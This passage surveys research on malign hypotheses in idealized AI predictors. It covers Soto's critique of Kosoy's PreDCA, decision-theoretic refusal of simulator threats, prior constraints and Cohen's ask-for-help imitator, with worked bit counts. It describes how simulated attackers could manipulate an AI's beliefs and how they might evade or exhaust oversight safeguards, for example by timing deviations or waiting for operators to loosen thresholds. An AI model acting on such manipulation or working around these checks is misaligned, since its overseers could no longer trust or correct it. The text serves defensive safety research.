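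For each hypothesis, the AI looks for its own precursors. If one of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis because it probably describes a simulation. This check can detect simulators because they could have chosen not to run the AI, which makes them precursors. If the AI keeps the hypothesis, it identifies the humans among the precursors and acts on a combination of their utility functions.

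A Cartesian hypothesis can be any program that outputs the right bits, and the formalism doesn't list the agents inside it. If a hypothesis instead describes a whole world and the programs running there, the AI can in principle search it for attackers. This use of embeddedness is different from using it to shorten the intended hypothesis.

Kosoy tries to find out what an agent wants by looking for a utility function and prior beliefs that explain its behaviour. The agent should do well by that function, and the explanation should not be contrived. One can always invent a function that rewards exactly what the agent does, but describing it takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, so it explains nothing. Kosoy conjectured that the right function for an ideal agent would be essentially unique. She has since noted that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may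 be true.

### Soto's critique and Kosoy's replies

Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, argues that the method detects which programs' outputs the world contains information about, rather than which programs the world runs. Suppose one program looks for a proof that a formal system is consistent, and another looks for a contradiction in it. If either succeeds, the other can't. An AI that knows this will treat their outputs as linked, so a world that runs only the first program would look different if the second program's output were different. By physicalism's definition, that world runs both programs.

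Soto gave a stranger example, a program that simulates a person in a room, gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and outputs whether the person screamed. Its single output might be linked to that of an ordinary proof search, and the AI might then conclude that a world running only the proof search contains a person. Kosoy replied that a world containing a person also runs many other computations, including everything the person does. A single linked bit contains none of these, so the AI wouldn't find a person in the proof-search world. This reply answers the example well. The issue matters for malign hypotheses because attackers would benefit if a few linked outputs could pass for a user.

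Soto was more worried about classification. Attackers can make themselves resemble humans as closely as the AI's test requires, so the test would have to be extremely precise. It would also have to rely on how humans compute, not what they are made of. This worry came from his main concern, that the AI still has to search an enormous space of hypotheses and remove the bad ones. That space might be as large as the space of possible programs for the AI itself, and searching it safely was the original problem.

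Kosoy answered that she no longer thought a model of human psychology or a filter for malign agents was necessary. Instead, the AI would identify its user by how closely the two interact. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person. The person sees everything the AI outputs, and the AI watches the person through a camera. Each quickly affects the other, and early in the AI's history no other agent is as closely connected to it. The AI keeps only hypotheses in which exactly one agent passes a fixed threshold of closeness.

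Soto objected that simulators could alter fine details of the simulation to speed up their own connection with the AI, or slow down the user's until only the simulators passed the threshold. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including its exchanges with the user, or the data will refute it. Soto pointed out that this still allows changes too small for the AI to notice. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would still leave the user within the threshold.

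She was more concerned about the case in which the simulators include only an imitation of the user, which also threatens her agreement conjecture. The test might not recognize a rough imitation as an agent, so it might have to accept rough imitations as well. Soto also doubted that any procedure could deal with so many possible attacks. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols are secure against every attack if their assumptions hold, and hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of that kind.

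She now calls the revised proposal computational superimitation. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents, picks out the user and infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, where the utility in each hypothesis is that of its user. In a further step, the possible users could bargain over the policy. The AI learns only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

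If the method worked, it would restore the protection in the first example. A simulation detailed enough to run the user's program contains a user with the same values as the real one. The simulators could still convince the AI that it was probably simulated, but not that its user shared their goals. They would have to offer something the real user valued, and the AI would again give no weight to an answer that changed nothing. Here the decision rule depends on embeddedness, because the AI can find the user's program only in hypotheses that describe a world running it.

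No part of this is proven. Kosoy describes the proposal as informal, and its safety depends on her agreement conjecture. She supports the conjecture by arguing that simulators who target Alice also have to run Bob if Alice can observe him closely, so Bob should take the simulation as seriously as Alice does. This argument requires Bob to be a physicalist too, and Kosoy considers it unclear whether human users are.

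### Refusing as a matter of policy

Simulations take resources to run, so attackers should run them only if they expect a return. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter inferred that malign hypotheses may be more a problem of decision theory than of belief. If an agent is sure to ignore simulators, they have no reason to simulate it, so it probably isn't in a simulation. For example, if a simulation uses one unit of resources and a compliant agent is worth 1,000 units to the simulators, simulating the agent is worthwhile only if it complies more than once in a thousand simulations. Kosoy had similarly suggested to Christiano that the attack resembles bargaining between agents who never meet, so a decision theory that blocks such bargains might block the attack too.

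A causal decision theorist considers only what its own act will bring about. Wyeth argued that such an agent won't make bargains with other universes and responds only to the universe it believes it is in. Another commenter answered that attackers can use this belief to make the agent behave as if it had made a bargain. Suppose aliens promise to run trillions of simulations of the agent and reward every copy that obeys, and the agent calculates that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in such simulations. If it cares about its own rewards, obeying has the higher expected value unless refusing in the real world would bring more than 999 times the reward the aliens promise.

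If the agent cares about the world and the copies' answers change nothing, causal reasoning gives the right result, as in the table's first row. Threats are harder for it to handle. If the simulators will harm any of the million copies that refuses, and the agent counts each harm as a loss of 0.01 units, refusing everywhere would gain 1,000 units in the original's world but lose 10,000 in the simulations. A causal decision theorist takes the existence of the copies as given, so it complies.

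An updateless agent also considers how its policy affects whether anyone makes the threat. If the simulators can predict that it will refuse, they have no reason to run the simulations, and the agent gains 1,000 units by refusing and loses nothing. Some simulators might run them anyway, out of spite or because they predicted wrongly. If the chance of that is r, refusing is worth 1,000 − 10,000r, which is positive if r is below 10 per cent.

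The agent therefore needs an estimate of r, which creates a problem for the argument for refusal. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that this model comes from an inductor whose prior may be malign. Under a malign hypothesis, the agent's world-model might just start to predict that nearly every available action leads to disaster, which would not look like a demand from simulators. To reject that prediction as manipulation, the agent would have to believe that its beliefs were corrupt, and this belief would come from the same inductor.

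The first commenter replied that the agent could ask what would be true if its decisions took no account of the simulators. The simulators would then have no motive to simulate it, so the probability that it was in their simulation would be zero. The other commenter didn't see what "taking no account" could mean for an agent that has to rely on its own world-model, and the first conceded that nobody has formalized this kind of reasoning. Refusing to be influenced may well work against simulators the agent can recognize. But even an updateless agent has to weigh the worlds where refusing deters them against the worlds where it doesn't, and those weights come from its prior.

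## Constraints on the prior and on when to act

If every decision rule relies on weights from a prior, a designer can change the prior, or let the system act only when the disputed weights make no difference. Kosoy, who proposed the two-tier defence in a comment on Taylor's post, wanted to do both.

In the earlier count of bits, the malign hypothesis led by B + W − W′ − A − S. B is the number of bits needed to specify the bridge rule, and W is the number needed to pick out the predictor among inductors. W′ is the number the attackers need to pick it out, and A + S is the number needed to specify their universe and its reading rule. A change to the prior helps if it lowers B or W, or raises W′, A or S.

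### Weighting inductors by importance

The influence update saves attackers W − W′ bits because they ignore inductors whose predictions hardly matter. Importance weighting would give the intended hypothesis the same saving. A naturalized inductor that weighted every inductor in the world by the influence of its decisions would need only about W′ bits to pick out an influential predictor. In the case with no bridge rule and A = 60, this would turn the malign hypothesis's 40-bit lead into an 80-bit lead for the intended hypothesis.

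Taylor hoped the same measure would also deal with zoo planets, since a natural Earth can go on to influence much more of the universe than any single zoo can. But the measure would have to be extremely accurate. If there are a trillion zoos and one natural Earth, the Earth keeps most of the weight only if each zoo gets less than a trillionth of the Earth's importance. If each zoo gets a billionth, the zoos together outweigh the Earth by a thousand to one.

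Aliens could exploit any error in the measure. For example, Taylor argues in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that inductors near regions where humans could live should count for more, so the designer would have to know where those regions are before the inductor had learned anything. She compares this to bargaining with aliens without knowing what one's own resources are worth. Christiano was also pessimistic about solving this problem.

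Christiano prefers a system that can work out for itself whatever the attackers have worked out, as he explained in the discussion under Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). If someone inside a hypothesis realizes that a certain class of decisions matters more and simulates only those, the system should realize this too and care more about its decisions in that class. The attackers would then gain no advantage from simulating fewer decisions. This is a demanding standard, because the system has to reason at least as well as any attacker its hypotheses contain. Kosoy replied that she didn't understand the proposal.

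### Making the predictor cheap to describe

The first tier of Kosoy's defence relies on a short program that searches for the place where the agent's source code runs. The designer could keep this program short by storing the source code as a built-in routine of the programming language, which a hypothesis could call in a few bits.

Suppose the call and the search take 30 bits together. They replace B + W, which came to 300 bits in the earlier example. Leaving out the bits that specify our physics, the intended hypothesis needs 30 bits, while the malign one needs 200 if A is 150 and 110 if A is 60. The intended hypothesis is therefore shorter by 170 or 80 bits. A malign program could also call the routine and display the code inside the attackers' universe so that they know which predictor to target. That would save at most the 30 bits of W′, so the intended hypothesis would still be shorter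 by 140 or 50 bits.

Kosoy added that the designer might supply models of physics, or even the agent's bridge rules. A built-in rule for reading the camera would reduce B to almost nothing. Built-in physics would shorten the intended hypothesis, but the attackers would still have to pick out our universe from all the others, unless a malign program passed the physics on to them.

But the designer has to get these routines right. If the built-in physics is slightly wrong, the true hypothesis has to include the correction. If someone moves or replaces the camera, the built-in bridge rule stops working and no longer saves any bits. The search for source code also needs a test of whether a piece of matter is running a program. The test has to be strict enough not to find the code in rocks, but loose enough to find it in the actual computer. Physicalism's bridge transform is an attempt at such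 a test.

### The choice of universal machine

Adding a built-in routine amounts to choosing a different universal machine, the idealized computer that runs the hypotheses and so determines their lengths. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this choice as the only parameter in the definition of Solomonoff's distribution, and adds that induction succeeds in the long run even if the choice is terrible. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also notes that the priors from different machines converge as data accumulate.

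These results offer little reassurance about attackers who need to succeed only once. Suppose that a 100-bit translator can convert programs from either of two languages into the other. Changing the language could then make the intended hypothesis up to 100 bits longer and the malign one up to 100 bits shorter, or the reverse. A malign hypothesis that was 100 bits shorter than the intended one could end up anywhere from 300 bits shorter to 100 bits longer. Demski remarks in *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) that Solomonoff induction leaves the choice of universal machine open and that malign-prior arguments show such choices can be important.

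Nobody has a good rule for choosing the prior. Christiano feared any plan to write down the right one, because attackers could exploit whatever the designer got wrong. His examples were omitting the anthropic update, lacking philosophical sophistication, and failing to account for logical facts that the attackers observed while evolving.

Kosoy answered that most biases in a prior aren't exploitable. Suppose a language gives universes built on a grid unusually short descriptions. This adds weight to attackers who evolved on grids, but they would tend to share the bias and concentrate on other grid universes, which makes them less competitive in ours. The argument seems right for attackers who judge simplicity by their own surroundings, but less convincing for those who study which languages people in other universes are likely to choose, as Christiano's original argument supposes they do.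 Kosoy didn't expect the written prior to match our real one perfectly, but thought it could match well enough.

### Penalizing computation

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior as much like Solomonoff's, except that it takes running time into account. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* argues for the speed prior by imagining a programmer who generates universes and is less likely to generate those that need more computation. If the best way of computing something takes n steps, its prior probability falls in proportion to 1/n, so each doubling of the running time adds roughly one bit to the penalty.

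A malign hypothesis that simulates a universe for 2^200 steps would therefore lose about 200 bits. If a direct model of the person in Taylor's sealed room needed only 2^50 steps, it would lose about 50 bits. That difference of 150 bits would be enough to overcome a 100-bit lead for the malign hypothesis. Taylor found the idea attractive because predicting a person shouldn't require thinking about aliens, and the zoo hypothesis needs a large universe around the person.

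She didn't expect the speed prior to work, though. A hypothesis can contain a general method of reasoning and apply it to the laws of physics to estimate the probability that the Earth is in a zoo, without simulating the universe that contains the zoos. Such a program could be short and fast. If it ran for 2^60 steps, its penalty would be only 10 bits larger than the direct model's.

A commenter asked how this could work, since the program would still have to simulate the aliens to learn what message they would send. The commenter also didn't see why an Earth under alien control should get more weight than an Earth without aliens, unless many zoo hypotheses added up. Nobody in the thread answered. The first question is a good one, because someone could know that aliens will interfere without knowing which bits they will send. But a manipulator with predictable aims might be easier to predict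 than to simulate, and a rough guess might be enough to mislead someone. Taylor herself said it wasn't clear how such reasoning would fit into a naturalized inductor.

A more severe penalty might help. Christiano pointed out that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In such a network, every step of computation needs its own parameters, and training has to set each of them correctly. A network with weight sharing reuses the same parameters in many places, much as the Game of Life applies the same rules to every cell. Taylor noted that a sufficiently large convolutional network, which shares weights, could simulate that game and so has the original problem. Without sharing, a simulated universe would need new parameters for every cell at every time step, which makes A enormous. But any benign hypothesis that applies one rule repeatedly would be penalized just as heavily.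 Taylor suggested studying whether a similar argument could cover some networks that do share weights.

### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

Kosoy's second tier is caution where the hypotheses diverge. Taylor compared it to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner may decline to answer when it is uncertain. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out a detailed version for a system that imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator. The imitator keeps a weight for each model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. At every step it does the following:

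1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designer chooses the number α.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the models it has kept gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.

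Suppose the demonstrator approves or refuses requests, α is 0.05, and there are four models.

| Model | Weight | Probability of approving | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth model's weight is below 0.05, so the imitator ignores it. The lowest probabilities among the other three are 0.3 for approving and 0.1 for refusing, so the imitator asks with probability 0.6. If it asks and the demonstrator approves, Bayes's rule reduces the third model's weight to about 0.03, and the imitator drops that model too. If a similar request comes next, the imitator approves with probability 0.8, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.1.

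As long as the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. A malign model can therefore make the imitator ask the demonstrator for help, but not do something the demonstrator would never do.

The theorems depend on w, the true model's starting weight. The probability that the imitator always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in 100,000, this is 99 per cent. The expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over an infinite run, is at most

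(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum is finite, so questions become rarer over time, although there may be infinitely many of them. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, if the imitator keeps the true model, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This guarantee is weak because the bound can fall very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator.

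In a small test, an imitator with about half a million models learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent's three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the number of requests would be about 2 × 10^50. The method can evidently need far fewer requests than the bound allows, at least when no model is malign.

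*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the pessimistic imitator to agents that seek reward but must stay close to a demonstrator's behaviour. The paper sums up this approach as "Don't do anything I might never do". An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over all its models, so it can't confidently rule out strange actions. It gives them small probabilities, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit.

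The guarantees require the true model to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many contexts. The last guarantee also requires the world to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Kosoy pointed out that a user's action and an AI's action are physically different events, and that attackers might exploit the difference. She also noted that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis.

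### How the number of questions grows

Asking for help makes the system safer only if it eventually asks less often. If the designer keeps α at a fixed fraction of w, the bound above grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Each extra bit in the true model's length then multiplies the bound by about 16, so 10 extra bits multiply it by about a trillion.

Christiano's example in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* shows that some growth in the number of questions is unavoidable as the correct hypothesis's weight falls. It has N equally weighted hypotheses about a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On all but one of the decisions, one bad hypothesis gives a different answer from all the others. On the remaining decision, all the bad hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer and only the correct one differs. The system can't tell this decision from the rest, so it has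 to ask every time. With a thousand hypotheses it asks a thousand questions, and halving the correct hypothesis's weight doubles that number.

Cohen replied that real data would eliminate most bad hypotheses many at a time. If the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he would expect at least half of the models that outweighed the true one to have predicted something else. The number of questions would then grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, until the remaining models were mainly ones that err on purpose.

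Kosoy sketched a rule that makes both stages explicit. It assumes that the person's choices are deterministic, that the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The system discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. Each remaining hypothesis predicts 0 or 1, and the system adds up the prior weights for each answer, counting only hypotheses that have made no mistakes. If one answer's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if all the counted hypotheses predict the same answer, the system gives that answer; otherwise, it asks the person.

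An answer that leads by more than ε would also win without the malign hypotheses, because they can't shift the balance by more than ε. While the total weight is much larger than ε, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the system asks a question, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. This stage takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, at most about ε/δ hypotheses remain, and each question eliminates at least one.

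The table keeps ε at 1/1,024 and makes the true hypothesis progressively longer. The first stage adds only about 10 questions in every row.

| Malign lead, log₂(ε/δ) | Questions in the second stage, at most | Time at one answer a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | about 1 | a minute |
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 2 years |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 2,000 years |
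| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 2 × 10^24 years |

Even Christiano's 30-bit requirement looks too lenient in the worst case. Christiano agreed that Kosoy's rule determines the number of questions for deterministic people. For people whose choices are partly random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, so a lead of 15 bits could mean a billion questions. The rule also assumes that asking is always safe, and Christiano wondered whether many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. Kosoy hoped to avoid this by starting with a single AI project to research how to organize the world.

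Pre-training on the person's answers helps with the first stage, but it doesn't improve ε/δ if the malign hypotheses imitate the person correctly until later.

### Whether the ratio could be 2^100

Christiano gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. He argued that if the models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended one to take 100 bits more than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. He thought it would be more surprising if the two lengths were almost identical.

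Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to compute the truth and also decide when to deviate from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part isn't always simpler than the whole. For example, the shortest model of a person may be a program that writes and runs a longer one, and the longer one may be the accurate model. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later rejected six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including Christiano's, which they call the Cartesian Demon Argument.

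Cohen also pointed out that weight alone doesn't create questions. A single malign hypothesis with 2^100 times the weight of the true one leads to only one question, because its first mistake eliminates it. Christiano answered that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, padding it with useless bits gives about 2^100 variants that are also shorter than the true one. But variants that behave identically would all err together, so they would add questions only if they deviated at different moments.

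Participants also disagree about whether attackers would spread out their deviations. Cohen argued that doing so helps attackers as a group by exhausting the person who answers questions, but gives no individual attacker a reason to go first, because whoever deviates only triggers a question and loses its weight. Christiano thought that competent attackers would avoid deviating when many others do, since the system is most likely to ask then. Another participant suggested that some attackers might sacrifice themselves because they would rather see another attacker in control than have the experiment end.

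Attackers might also wait until the operators tire of answering questions and raise α. Cohen mentions this possibility but would judge the system by the long-run share of steps on which it asks, not by the total number of questions. A designer who adopted that standard would have less reason to loosen the threshold after a billion questions.

### Giving bridge rules their own allowance

Kosoy had at first argued that a very large ratio would mean we really do live in a simulation. She withdrew this for Cartesian predictors, because attackers can get a large lead from the bridge rule alone. In reply to Christiano she sketched a change to the prior:

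1. Draw a hypothesis from the universal prior.
2. Choose a number of states, usually a large one, from a simple distribution.
3. Draw a finite automaton with that many states at random. This is a simple machine that moves from state to state according to a table as it reads its input.
4. Pass the hypothesis's output through the automaton.

The physics is drawn from the universal prior and may be slow to run, even if its description is short. The automaton acts as the bridge rule, which has to run quickly but may have a long description. Since every hypothesis gets the same large allowance for its bridge rule, attackers shouldn't gain anything from a short one. If this worked, B and S would no longer affect the lead. Kosoy hoped to prove an agreement theorem for agents with this prior, like the one she conjectures for physicalists.

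Christiano had considered something similar and saw a problem with "giant" universes that run every possible computation. The physics would be very short, and the bridge rule could pick out the desired computation without adding to the description length. Kosoy answered that the choice would add length, because the automaton would need a particular table. Picking out a program of n bits has a probability of roughly m^(−n) if the automaton has m states. For a 100-bit program and a million states, that is about 2,000 bits, so the giant universe does much worse than a hypothesis that contains the program directly.

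Her answer seems to create a new problem, though, because a bridge rule for a real camera would also need a particular table, and by the same arithmetic each of its entries might take about 20 bits. The intended hypothesis could then need more bits for its bridge rule than it did before. This problem is unresolved in Kosoy's sketch, but infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids it by having no bridge rule.

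### Systems that only approximate the ideal

Real systems can't compute a universal prior, and their errors may be largest on the hypotheses that matter most. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies a learned predictor whose expected extra loss in training, compared with the ideal mixture, is at most η bits. If the shortest description of the true world takes K bits, the extra prediction error in that world can be of order

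κ × η × 2^K,

where κ measures how much more often the agent enters some situations in use than it did in training. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable worlds within one universal mixture can have errors this large. If κ is 1, η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, the expression comes to about a million. The total squared error can't exceed twice the number of steps, so a bound of that size says nothing about runs shorter than about half a million steps.

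Suwandi's theorems don't mention attackers, but a longer description of the true world is dangerous there too, because each extra bit doubles the possible error. For agents that can hand control to a mentor, Suwandi derives a cautious threshold that ensures the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. But this guarantee becomes harder to achieve in proportion to how improbable the agent's history is, and attackers may prefer unusual moments. Even an approximate agent that defers exactly when the ideal one would can fail to avoid a harmful event in a particular world.

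### Which constraints need embeddedness first

Importance weighting needs an embedded predictor, because a Cartesian hypothesis is a program for a stream of bits and doesn't identify any inductors to weigh. Giving hypotheses a short way to refer to the predictor requires part of a theory of embedded prediction. The predictor's source code is easy to add to the programming language, but finding where that code runs depends on an account of what it means for matter to run a program.

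Penalties on computation and the choice of universal machine apply as well to a Cartesian predictor as to an embedded one, although neither constraint is supported by a convincing argument yet. Kosoy's separate allowance for bridge rules is also meant for a Cartesian predictor, to give it the main benefit of embeddedness by changing only the prior.

Confidence thresholds don't formally need embeddedness either. Cohen notes that his imitator has none of the usual embedding problems, because it can be bigger than the person it models. But if bridge rules give attackers a 100-bit lead, a person could answer all the imitator's questions only if the designer first removed or shortened those rules.
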